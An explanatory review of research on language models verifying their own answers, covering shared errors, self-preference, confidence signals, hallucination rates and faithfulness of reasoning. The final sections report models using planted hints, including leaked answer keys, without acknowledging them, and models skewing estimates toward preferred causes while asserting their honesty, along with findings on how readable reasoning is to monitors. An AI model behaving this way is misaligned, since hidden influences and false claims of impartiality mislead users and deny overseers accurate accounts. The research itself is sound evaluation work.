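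The formula explains why the benefit was so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering ρ by 0.1 reduces the shared misses by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points. A slightly less accurate partner can cancel that reduction. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is better than relying on model family. However, the models judged a fixed set of claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

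They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the test misses consistent mistakes. Two models that both learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia would accept Sydney, reject Canberra and appear to agree on the truth.

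### Wrong answers with the author hidden

A better way to separate likeness from skill is to give every checker the same wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easy each model's errors were to accept.

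All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than the other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a checker accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, those ratios mean it would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

These checkers performed poorly overall. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones, and almost half of their verdicts were wrong. Medical images are also unusually hard. In a smaller comparison, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general image questions than on medical ones.

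Since the researchers hid who wrote each answer and started a new conversation, neither a label nor the memory of having written the answer can explain the result. But the models could produce this result without recognising their own work. A checker that reads its own wrong answer has by definition already got the question wrong, whereas another model's wrong answer may be to a question that the checker can answer correctly, which makes the error easy to spot. The two adjustments that Jin and colleagues describe do not remove this difference.

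Another of their experiments suggests that gaps in what the model knows or can see account for much of the effect. When the models solved the same questions again without being shown the earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. If a model misreads an image the same way twice, its second reading will confirm its first. The results of Lu and colleagues are consistent with this, because checking helped less on tasks that depend on recalling facts, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the main model.

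Repeating the check does not solve this. When Jin and colleagues used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted at the end. The models corrected no more than 6%. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) gives an upper bound of 1/β on how much acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is right, where β is the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts. If a checker accepts 71% of wrong answers, the bound is 1.4. Five acceptances could multiply the odds by more than five only if the checks were independent, which they are not if they miss the same errors.

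A narrower question did help. The researchers took the model's answer and a rival answer, found the smallest visible difference between them, and asked the model to report on that detail without showing it either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the right ones. A model can therefore provide some new evidence about its own answer if it has to look at something specific.

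### Preference for familiar text

An older explanation is that models favour text that resembles their own. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models comparing news summaries tended to prefer the ones they had written, and that this preference correlated with their ability to recognise them. A weakness of early studies like this is that a model might have been right to prefer its own summaries because they were better.

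Later studies dealt with this by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this method still exaggerates the preference. A model that got a question wrong may also be unsure which of two answers is better, and pick its own about half the time by chance. To correct for that, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer.

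When they applied this to four earlier studies, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had given its own worse answers a 33.5% chance of winning on a reading test, but it favoured other models' wrong answers even more.

Some self-preference remained after the correction, and in one set of tests it was larger in larger models. On general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the corrected preference was about zero or slightly negative for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. It rose to 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models are worse judges of themselves, and here the correction removes one of the main alternative explanations.

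Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of answers about images, and Qwen models mostly favoured related models as well. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of data on whether models favour text written by models, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge that a text is its own or someone else's can also bias it in either direction, so a test of self-preference needs to hide who wrote each text.

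A checker may find an argument more plausible when it takes the steps the checker would have taken, even if the checker doesn't recognise the writing as its own. Lu and colleagues' similarity result is compatible with this, and they found the same tendency when they measured the probability the checker assigned to a solution's text. But some text is easy for every model to predict, and similar models also share knowledge gaps, so these results don't show that familiarity is the cause.

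### Errors a model can correct but leaves alone

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but does not use it. Tsui (2025) showed this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asked for 1 + 1 and said the answer was 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's reply before letting it continue. The example model corrected the user but did not correct the error in its own reply.

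The *blind spot* is the proportion by which a model's success rate falls when an error is in its own reply rather than in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, tested on three sets of problems from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the planted errors, and from 79% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89%.

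Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Most examples used to fine-tune ordinary models show polished answers, so they rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In the two largest collections of reasoning examples that Tsui examined, the typical example contained 30 to 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%, and models built for reasoning had little or no blind spot. This is good evidence that training causes the problem and that it is less severe in newer models.

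The 64.5% figure does not measure how often models fail to correct their natural errors, because planted errors are often ones the model would never have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They could have caught these errors in their own output but did not. The rest include errors they lacked the knowledge to catch, though it is unclear how many.

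The explanations therefore apply to different cases. A lack of knowledge cannot explain Tsui's blind spot, because the model corrects the same error when it comes from the user. A preference for its own writing cannot easily explain it either, because the model did not write the error. A lack of corrections in the training data does not explain the results of Jin and colleagues, whose checkers saw each answer as outside material in a new conversation. For that kind of separate check, shared knowledge gaps look like the biggest problem. Familiar text may also contribute, but its effect looks smaller and is less certain.

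### Fresh conversations, training and outside evidence

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that trying sometimes made their answers worse (recounted in Song, 2026, *Cross-Context Review*). Stechly and colleagues also doubted that models could verify their own answers. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

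The easiest remedy is to move the answer to a new conversation. The model then receives its own text as outside material, which should remove the blind spot that Tsui measured. The new conversation also leaves out the reasoning that led to the mistake. That reasoning can do harm even after the model has rejected it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft in the conversation could distort a model's next attempt at an arithmetic puzzle even after the model had recognised that the draft was wrong.

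Direct tests of reviewing in a new conversation are less encouraging. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. A review in a new conversation found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original conversation found 28%. The new conversation scored slightly higher on a measure that also penalises false alarms, but the difference could easily be chance. The new conversation did clearly beat a second review in the original conversation. An earlier version of the study reported a larger advantage, which disappeared when Song excluded a run with unreliable records. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also provides little evidence about mistakes that come from gaps in the model's own knowledge.

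Models do not always review their own work leniently. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it solved 52. Gemini and an unrelated model, gpt-oss-20b, then reviewed the solutions, and Gemini revised each rejected solution once.

| | Same model | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
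| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Precision of accepted answers | 83% | 71% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

Tanveer concludes that the unrelated reviewer was better, and it was for this procedure, although the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. But judging by the precision figures, self-review had the larger verifier gain, 31 points against 19, so it would have been the better choice for a system that withholds rejected answers or sends them to a stronger model. Self-review fell short in repair, since the main model fixed only 9 of the 41 wrong answers that it had correctly rejected. The result is a useful exception to the general pattern, but the comparison is rough because it covers one pair of models on 100 problems, and 16% of the unrelated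 model's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

Training can improve a model's ability to check itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded some small Qwen2.5 models for solving mathematics problems and others only for correctly judging their own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch. The smallest model got better at checking its own answers only when it was trained to check them, and this training also raised its problem-solving accuracy about as much as direct training did. The 7-billion-parameter model solved problems about equally well after either kind of training, but wrote only a quarter as much text after learning to check.

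The skill carried over to solutions by another model. Accuracy in judging these rose from 46% to 62% for the smallest model and from 64% to 70% for the largest, but for the largest, learning to solve problems worked nearly as well, with 69%. The training also left out the errors that self-checking is most likely to miss. Chen and colleagues discarded problems that the model got wrong on every attempt, because these gave it little to learn from.

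A model that can run commands has another advantage, because it can collect evidence that was not in its original answer. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the state of the computer at the point where each model first had a complete solution, ran the official test on it, and compared the model's own checks with the result.

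The models checked their solutions more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 93% of cases. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and the models repaired just under half of those they caught. Only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, partly because the tasks were hard. The published rates imply that roughly a third of first solutions were right, so a solution that passed was more likely to be right than first solutions were overall. The models' work after their first solution raised the share of completed tasks by 25 percentage points.

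Luo and colleagues then tried to train these skills. A smaller model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, and a stronger model then checked and repaired it. The smaller model learned only from the stronger model's part. This raised its success rate by 10 to 17 points, depending on the model, and worked better than learning from tasks the stronger model had done from start to finish. The smaller model seemed to benefit from practice on its own mistakes. In a separate comparison, a 9-billion-parameter model completed 33% of tasks when its training examples continued from its own attempts and 29% when they continued from the stronger model's, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs.

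## Confidence and agreement as signs of error

A program can look for signs of error without asking any model whether the answer is right. It can ask the main model how sure it is, read the probabilities the model assigned to its words, put the same question to it several times, or measure how improbable its answer is according to a second model. Most of these signals measure doubt, so they only help when the main model is unsure about the answers it gets wrong.

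### Stated confidence and the probability of "true"

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. Among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. But calibration isn't enough to find errors. A model that gets 80% of all questions right and states 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

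Researchers therefore also measure how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones, usually with a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The score depends only on how the signal ranks the answers, so a model that overstates its confidence on every answer can still score well.

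The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one, but small models give inaccurate figures. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) asked ten small open models to estimate their chance of getting factual multiple-choice questions right. The correlation between these estimates and the models' actual accuracy averaged 0.04, almost zero. Larger models may do better. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) cites 2023 work by Tian and colleagues in which larger models trained on human feedback gave calibrated confidence figures.

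Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured a model's confidence without asking it to state a number. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and read the probability the model gave to the word "yes". A written "yes" looks the same whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99, so reading the probability adds information. But a model that has learned a wrong fact will probably also give "yes" a high probability when asked whether that fact is true.

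The method works poorly with small checker models. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters judged other models' answers this way. Their average AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53 on three tests of knowledge and reading, and 0.60 on grade-school mathematics.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When a model is unsure, repeated attempts at the same question tend to produce different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) turned this into a measure called *semantic entropy*. The program samples several answers at a temperature above zero, and a language model groups the ones that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

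*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum runs over all the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. The entropy is −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3), or about 0.61 nats. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, and ten identical ones would give 0. Grouping answers by meaning keeps differences in wording from raising the entropy. If the seven Canberra answers came in three wordings, used three, two and two times, and the program counted each wording separately, the entropy would rise to 1.37 nats even though the model still answered Canberra seven times out of ten.

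The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the score is the same whichever group is right. Seven answers of Sydney and three of Canberra also give 0.61, and ten answers of Sydney give 0, just as ten answers of Canberra do. Measuring agreement can therefore show that a model's answers vary, but it misses a mistake that the model makes every time. It can also mark right answers as doubtful, as in the first example, where most of the answers are Canberra.

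### How surprising an answer is to a second model

A second model may catch a settled mistake because it learned from different text or learned more from the same text. Gorbett and Jana, who also worked on the study of shared errors described earlier, measured this without having the second model write anything. The checker reads the question and the main model's answer once, and the program records the probability that the checker gave to each token of the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, the checker's surprise is

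cross-model perplexity = exp[−(1/*T*) Σ log *pₜ*]

If the answer is one token, the surprise is 2 when the checker gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 50 when it gave 0.02. In one of the researchers' examples, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability.

They also computed *cross-model entropy* from the same reading. This is the entropy of the checker's probabilities at each position in the answer, averaged over all positions. It measures how unsure the checker was about what would come next, regardless of what the main model wrote next.

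Gorbett and Jana tested seven models from five families, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects; TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with or without a document to read; and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with written solutions. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs in which the checker's accuracy was more than 5 percentage points above the main model's.

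| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with document | TriviaQA without document | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's own entropy, one answer | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Checker's probability of "yes" | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Checker's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Checker's entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Checker answers for itself | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

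For detecting errors, sampling ten answers added little to the main model's entropy on the three short-answer tests, but a good deal in mathematics. A written solution contains many words the model could have chosen differently without changing the result, so uncertainty about the next word is a poor guide to uncertainty about the final number.

The checker's surprise was a much better sign of error than the main model's own entropy on MMLU, and about equal or worse on TriviaQA. On all four tests, it was a worse sign than whether the checker's own answer matched the main model's. When answers are long, measuring surprise takes less compute than having the checker write its own answer, because reading a text takes far less compute than writing one. The saving is small on multiple-choice questions, where the checker's own answer is a single letter.

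A signal that takes little compute is most useful for deciding which questions to send to the stronger model, since an operator who already has the stronger model's answer to every question might as well use those answers. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this routing would close, averaged over every possible share of questions sent on. Choosing questions at random would close half of the gap on average. Choosing by surprise closed 80% on MMLU and 63% on GSM8K, while choosing by the main model's own entropy closed 55% and 58%.

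The averages hide large differences between pairs of models. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, Qwen's surprise scored 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy did no better than chance. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with documents, Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, which is worse than chance, and Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. The results with documents are a little suspect, though, because Llama-3-8B got 67% of the questions right from memory but only 43% when it was given a document. Some of its "errors" may have been answers in the wrong format.

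Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a checker from a different family doesn't need to be more capable than the main model, but their own figures make this doubtful. OLMo's two best checkers on MMLU were the same size as OLMo but 15 and 5 points more accurate. When OLMo checked Mistral, which was equally accurate, OLMo's surprise scored only 0.58.

Checkers from a different model family had no clear advantage either. In seven cases, a small model was checked by both a larger model from its own family and an unrelated model of about the same size as the larger one. Surprise worked better with the related checker every time, although some of the differences were tiny. Lu and colleagues found the opposite for written verdicts. The main model's phrasing may be less surprising to a related checker, so that the checker's surprise depends more on the content, but this can't explain the results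 on MMLU, where the answers were single letters.

### When the checker is the weaker model

Many people want to use a small model to check a large one. Gorbett and Jana didn't test this, because their checker was always at least as accurate as the main model. The closest cases are five pairs in which the checker was at most 3 points more accurate. In all five, the main model's entropy predicted its errors better than the checker's surprise did. They suspect that surprise is even less useful when the checker is less accurate than the main model.

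When a checker is much less accurate than the main model, most of their disagreements can be false alarms. Suppose the main model is right on 90% of questions, the checker is right on 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, the checker disagrees with the main model on 360 that the main model got right. It disagrees on at most 100 that the main model got wrong, and on fewer if the two sometimes give the same wrong answer. So at least 78% of the disagreements are false alarms.

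Surprise might do better than this if the checker spreads its probability over many answers when its training hasn't covered the question, and shows high surprise only when there is good reason for it. Small models don't reliably do this, and without a test on weaker checkers, there is no good evidence that their surprise would still indicate errors. The main model's probabilities, if available, may be more useful to a small checker than its own.

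### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Because stated confidence is so poor in small models, Yax and colleagues tried to train a better measure. They gave each of their ten models an adapter and a probe that turns the model's activations into a number between 0 and 1. They trained both parts to predict, before the model answered, the probability that the original model would give to the correct option. The questions came from science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions covered topics that were not in the training set.

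The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose to 0.73 on average. Some of this improvement may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number, because the researchers compared a stated figure before training with a probe after it. They were more interested in what the probe had learned to track, and considered two possibilities. One was the model's accuracy on the question. The other was its *output consistency*, which they define as

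consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. It is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks at random.

Accuracy and consistency can differ a great deal. The model that learned the wrong capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.90 and Canberra 0.08. If two other cities share the remaining 0.02, its accuracy on the question is 0.08 and its consistency is 0.72. The model that favoured Canberra gives it 0.70, Sydney 0.25, and divides the rest between the other two cities. Its accuracy is 0.70 and its consistency is 0.44. A confidence score that tracks consistency would therefore rate the mistaken model above the correct one.

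The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy in arithmetic, where the training and test topics were very similar. On medical questions, where the topics were further apart, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

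Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance level with four options, on the medical questions. Its actual accuracy on many of them was much lower because it reliably chose the same wrong option. To predict a result below chance, the trained model would need some evidence that its favourite option was wrong.

Yax and colleagues interpret the two signals as two kinds of self-knowledge. The model can estimate its consistency on any question from its own internal state. It learns about its accuracy from examples, much as an outside observer could, so this knowledge applies only to familiar kinds of question. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle layers, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This suggests that the model represents its consistency well before the final layer, and that the probe was not just reading the final answer probabilities.

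A false belief and a true one may produce the same internal signal, in which case a settled mistake may be undetectable from inside the model. The evidence fits this, but it covers only small models answering multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers may run into a contradiction and lose confidence in a mistake. Operators would be safer assuming that a trained confidence score needs retesting whenever the questions change.

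### Acting on confidence

A model can produce a plausible confidence figure by imitating how people talk about being sure. Ackerman tried to avoid this problem by borrowing from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can skip a test they are likely to fail. In the *Delegate Game*, a model first sees a teammate's results on questions similar to the difficult ones it will receive. It then answers each question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should pass on those.

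Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on science questions and obscure factual ones. Each model had answered the same questions earlier, so Ackerman could compare its decisions about whether to answer with its earlier results. Some questions look hard to anyone, so Ackerman controlled for features such as length, topic and rated difficulty. Models were still more likely to choose to answer questions they had got right earlier, but the relation was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3. Newer models generally did better, but few did well on all four sets of questions.

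The relation was stronger when Ackerman used the entropy of the earlier answer instead of whether it was right, with correlations of almost 0.5 for the best model. This fits the results of Yax and colleagues, since the models' choices seem to have depended more on how settled their answers were than on whether they were right. It also suggests that some of the weakness lies in the confidence signal itself, because even a model that used its confidence perfectly would keep questions on which it was confidently wrong.

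The models also made poor use of the information they had. Nearly 30% of the surface features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models rarely delegated. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Team accuracy matters more to an operator than the correlations, because a model that decides when to escalate has to do better than a rule that always uses the stronger model.

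The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the earlier test, told that its previous answer was wrong but not what it was, and asked for a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that answer. Because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told only that its previous answer had been lost.

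Many models changed their answers more often when the prompt said they had been wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect self-prediction would require. They might also have done this by choosing an implausible option or answering more randomly. Ackerman could rule out these explanations on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI. OpenAI's models were also the ones that delegated so reluctantly, so the ability to anticipate an answer seems to be separate from the ability to act on doubt about it.

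Ackerman concludes that the models have limited self-knowledge that depends on the context. This seems right for the models tested, though they are now more than a year old. The controls can't rule out every outward sign of difficulty, and the games don't establish privileged access, because establishing it requires a comparison with a second model.

### How often leading models guess

Saying "I don't know" is an everyday version of the Delegate Game. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 80% for a four-point penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, because most benchmarks reward guessing. The current version, described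 in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, has 3,000 private questions that models answer in their own words without tools.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) puts the rate at 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Leading models therefore differ widely in how often they guess, even though all of them know a lot.

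The company also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, from which readers can estimate what a user would see.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |

Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong. About one in fourteen of the answers Carbon gives is wrong, so a larger share of a checker's alarms about Carbon's answers would be mistaken.

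Hallucination rates are hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and those differ from model to model. If a model went from 65% right with a hallucination rate of 50% to 75% right with a rate of 59%, it would guess more often by this measure, but its wrong answers would fall from 17.5% to about 15% of all questions. The increase in the rate from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect this change in which questions are counted.

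A low rate does not prove self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On Artificial Analysis' results page, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the lowest rate after the two Gemini models, at 8%. To find out how closely a model's refusals match what it doesn't know, researchers would have to make it answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

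## Why a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected examples of human confabulation in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The stockings were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the fabric, and denied that position had played a part when the researchers asked.

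Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually infer the causes of their behaviour from general ideas about why people do things, much as a stranger would. In another of their studies, outsiders guessed which lists of words would influence other people's answers. Their guesses closely matched what the participants believed had influenced them, but neither group was good at identifying the lists that really had an effect. The participants therefore had no inside knowledge of this kind of cause, though they may have had it of other kinds.

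A language model's training text contains many human explanations of choices, calculations and moods, so the model can infer a convincing explanation of its own behavior whether or not that explanation is true. If it answers B and a user asks why, it can give the reasons a sensible person would have for choosing B. Researchers can test such an explanation by introducing a known cause for the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it, or by tracing the model's computation and comparing it with the explanation.

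Most tests with planted causes examine a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it mentions whatever influenced the answer. The model reads its own reasoning as it writes the answer, so the reasoning is usually one cause of the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But the reasoning can still leave out other causes.

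### Planted hints

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Turpin's team added biases to prompts, for example by attributing a suggested answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

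Young repeated the test on 12 open models from nine families. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hint's answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the question. The model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended heavily on the kind of hint.

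| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

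Models most often acknowledged the hints that involved breaking rules, perhaps because they considered whether they should use them. Young cites a similar result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A checker that reads a model's reasoning may therefore detect an obvious temptation to cheat more easily than ordinary deference to an expert.

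The exact percentages are less reliable than they seem. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the reasoning, but a second method, based on keywords and a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 83%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68% and 99%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Some answers may also have switched by chance, in which case there was no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

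A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in the reasoning about 88% of the time, but in the final answer only 29% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for an answer, not a list of influences. Either way, a checker that sees only the final answer will miss most of these cases.

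A model's written reasoning is more likely to reveal that it used a hint when the hint takes work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple and complex hints on eleven models. All eleven sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though how often they did so varied about tenfold. They rarely did this with complex hints, except for Qwen3.5-122B, whose rate of unmentioned use was 17 percentage points above the level without a hint. A plausible reason is that when a model needs written steps to work out what a hint means, it can't easily leave them out. If so, someone reading the reasoning is more likely to catch a complicated scheme than a simple bias.

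### Biases that nobody hinted at

Planted hints are becoming less useful because recent models often ignore them. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked instead for biases that come from a model's own preferences. In one of their tests, a user asks for an accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a certain threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause, and one below it a donation to a bad cause. Another version swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the "good" side half the time. If *p* is the share of estimates that do so, then

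bias = 2(*p* − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning around 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the leading models, at 0.16. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million spots. Its successive estimates were 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and 36 million. It called the 48 million estimate "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed" before lowering it twice more. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good cause.

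A single estimate can't prove bias, because an unbiased model would sometimes give the same number. Betley and colleagues therefore calculated how many estimates must have been biased to produce the overall pattern, then assumed that as many of these as possible came with reasoning that admitted the bias. Even under this assumption, which favored the models, a large share of the Claude models' biased estimates came with reasoning that denied any bias. The researchers mostly read summaries of the reasoning, because companies rarely release the full text. The full reasoning they obtained from Claude Opus 4.8 admitted the bias even less often than the summaries did.

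The bet is artificial, and the researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of models. A model that cares little about the donation will also look unbiased. But a more realistic test gave similar results. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. The models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate.

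Betley and colleagues argue that a model that keeps adjusting its estimate while insisting that it is honest is either unaware of what it is doing or dishonest. Their tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the model's explanation is equally misleading in both cases to a user who relies on it.

Researchers can also find the cause of a behaviour by experiment. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to see which edits change that behaviour. Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the range of a function as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The code named two values "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had misled the model.

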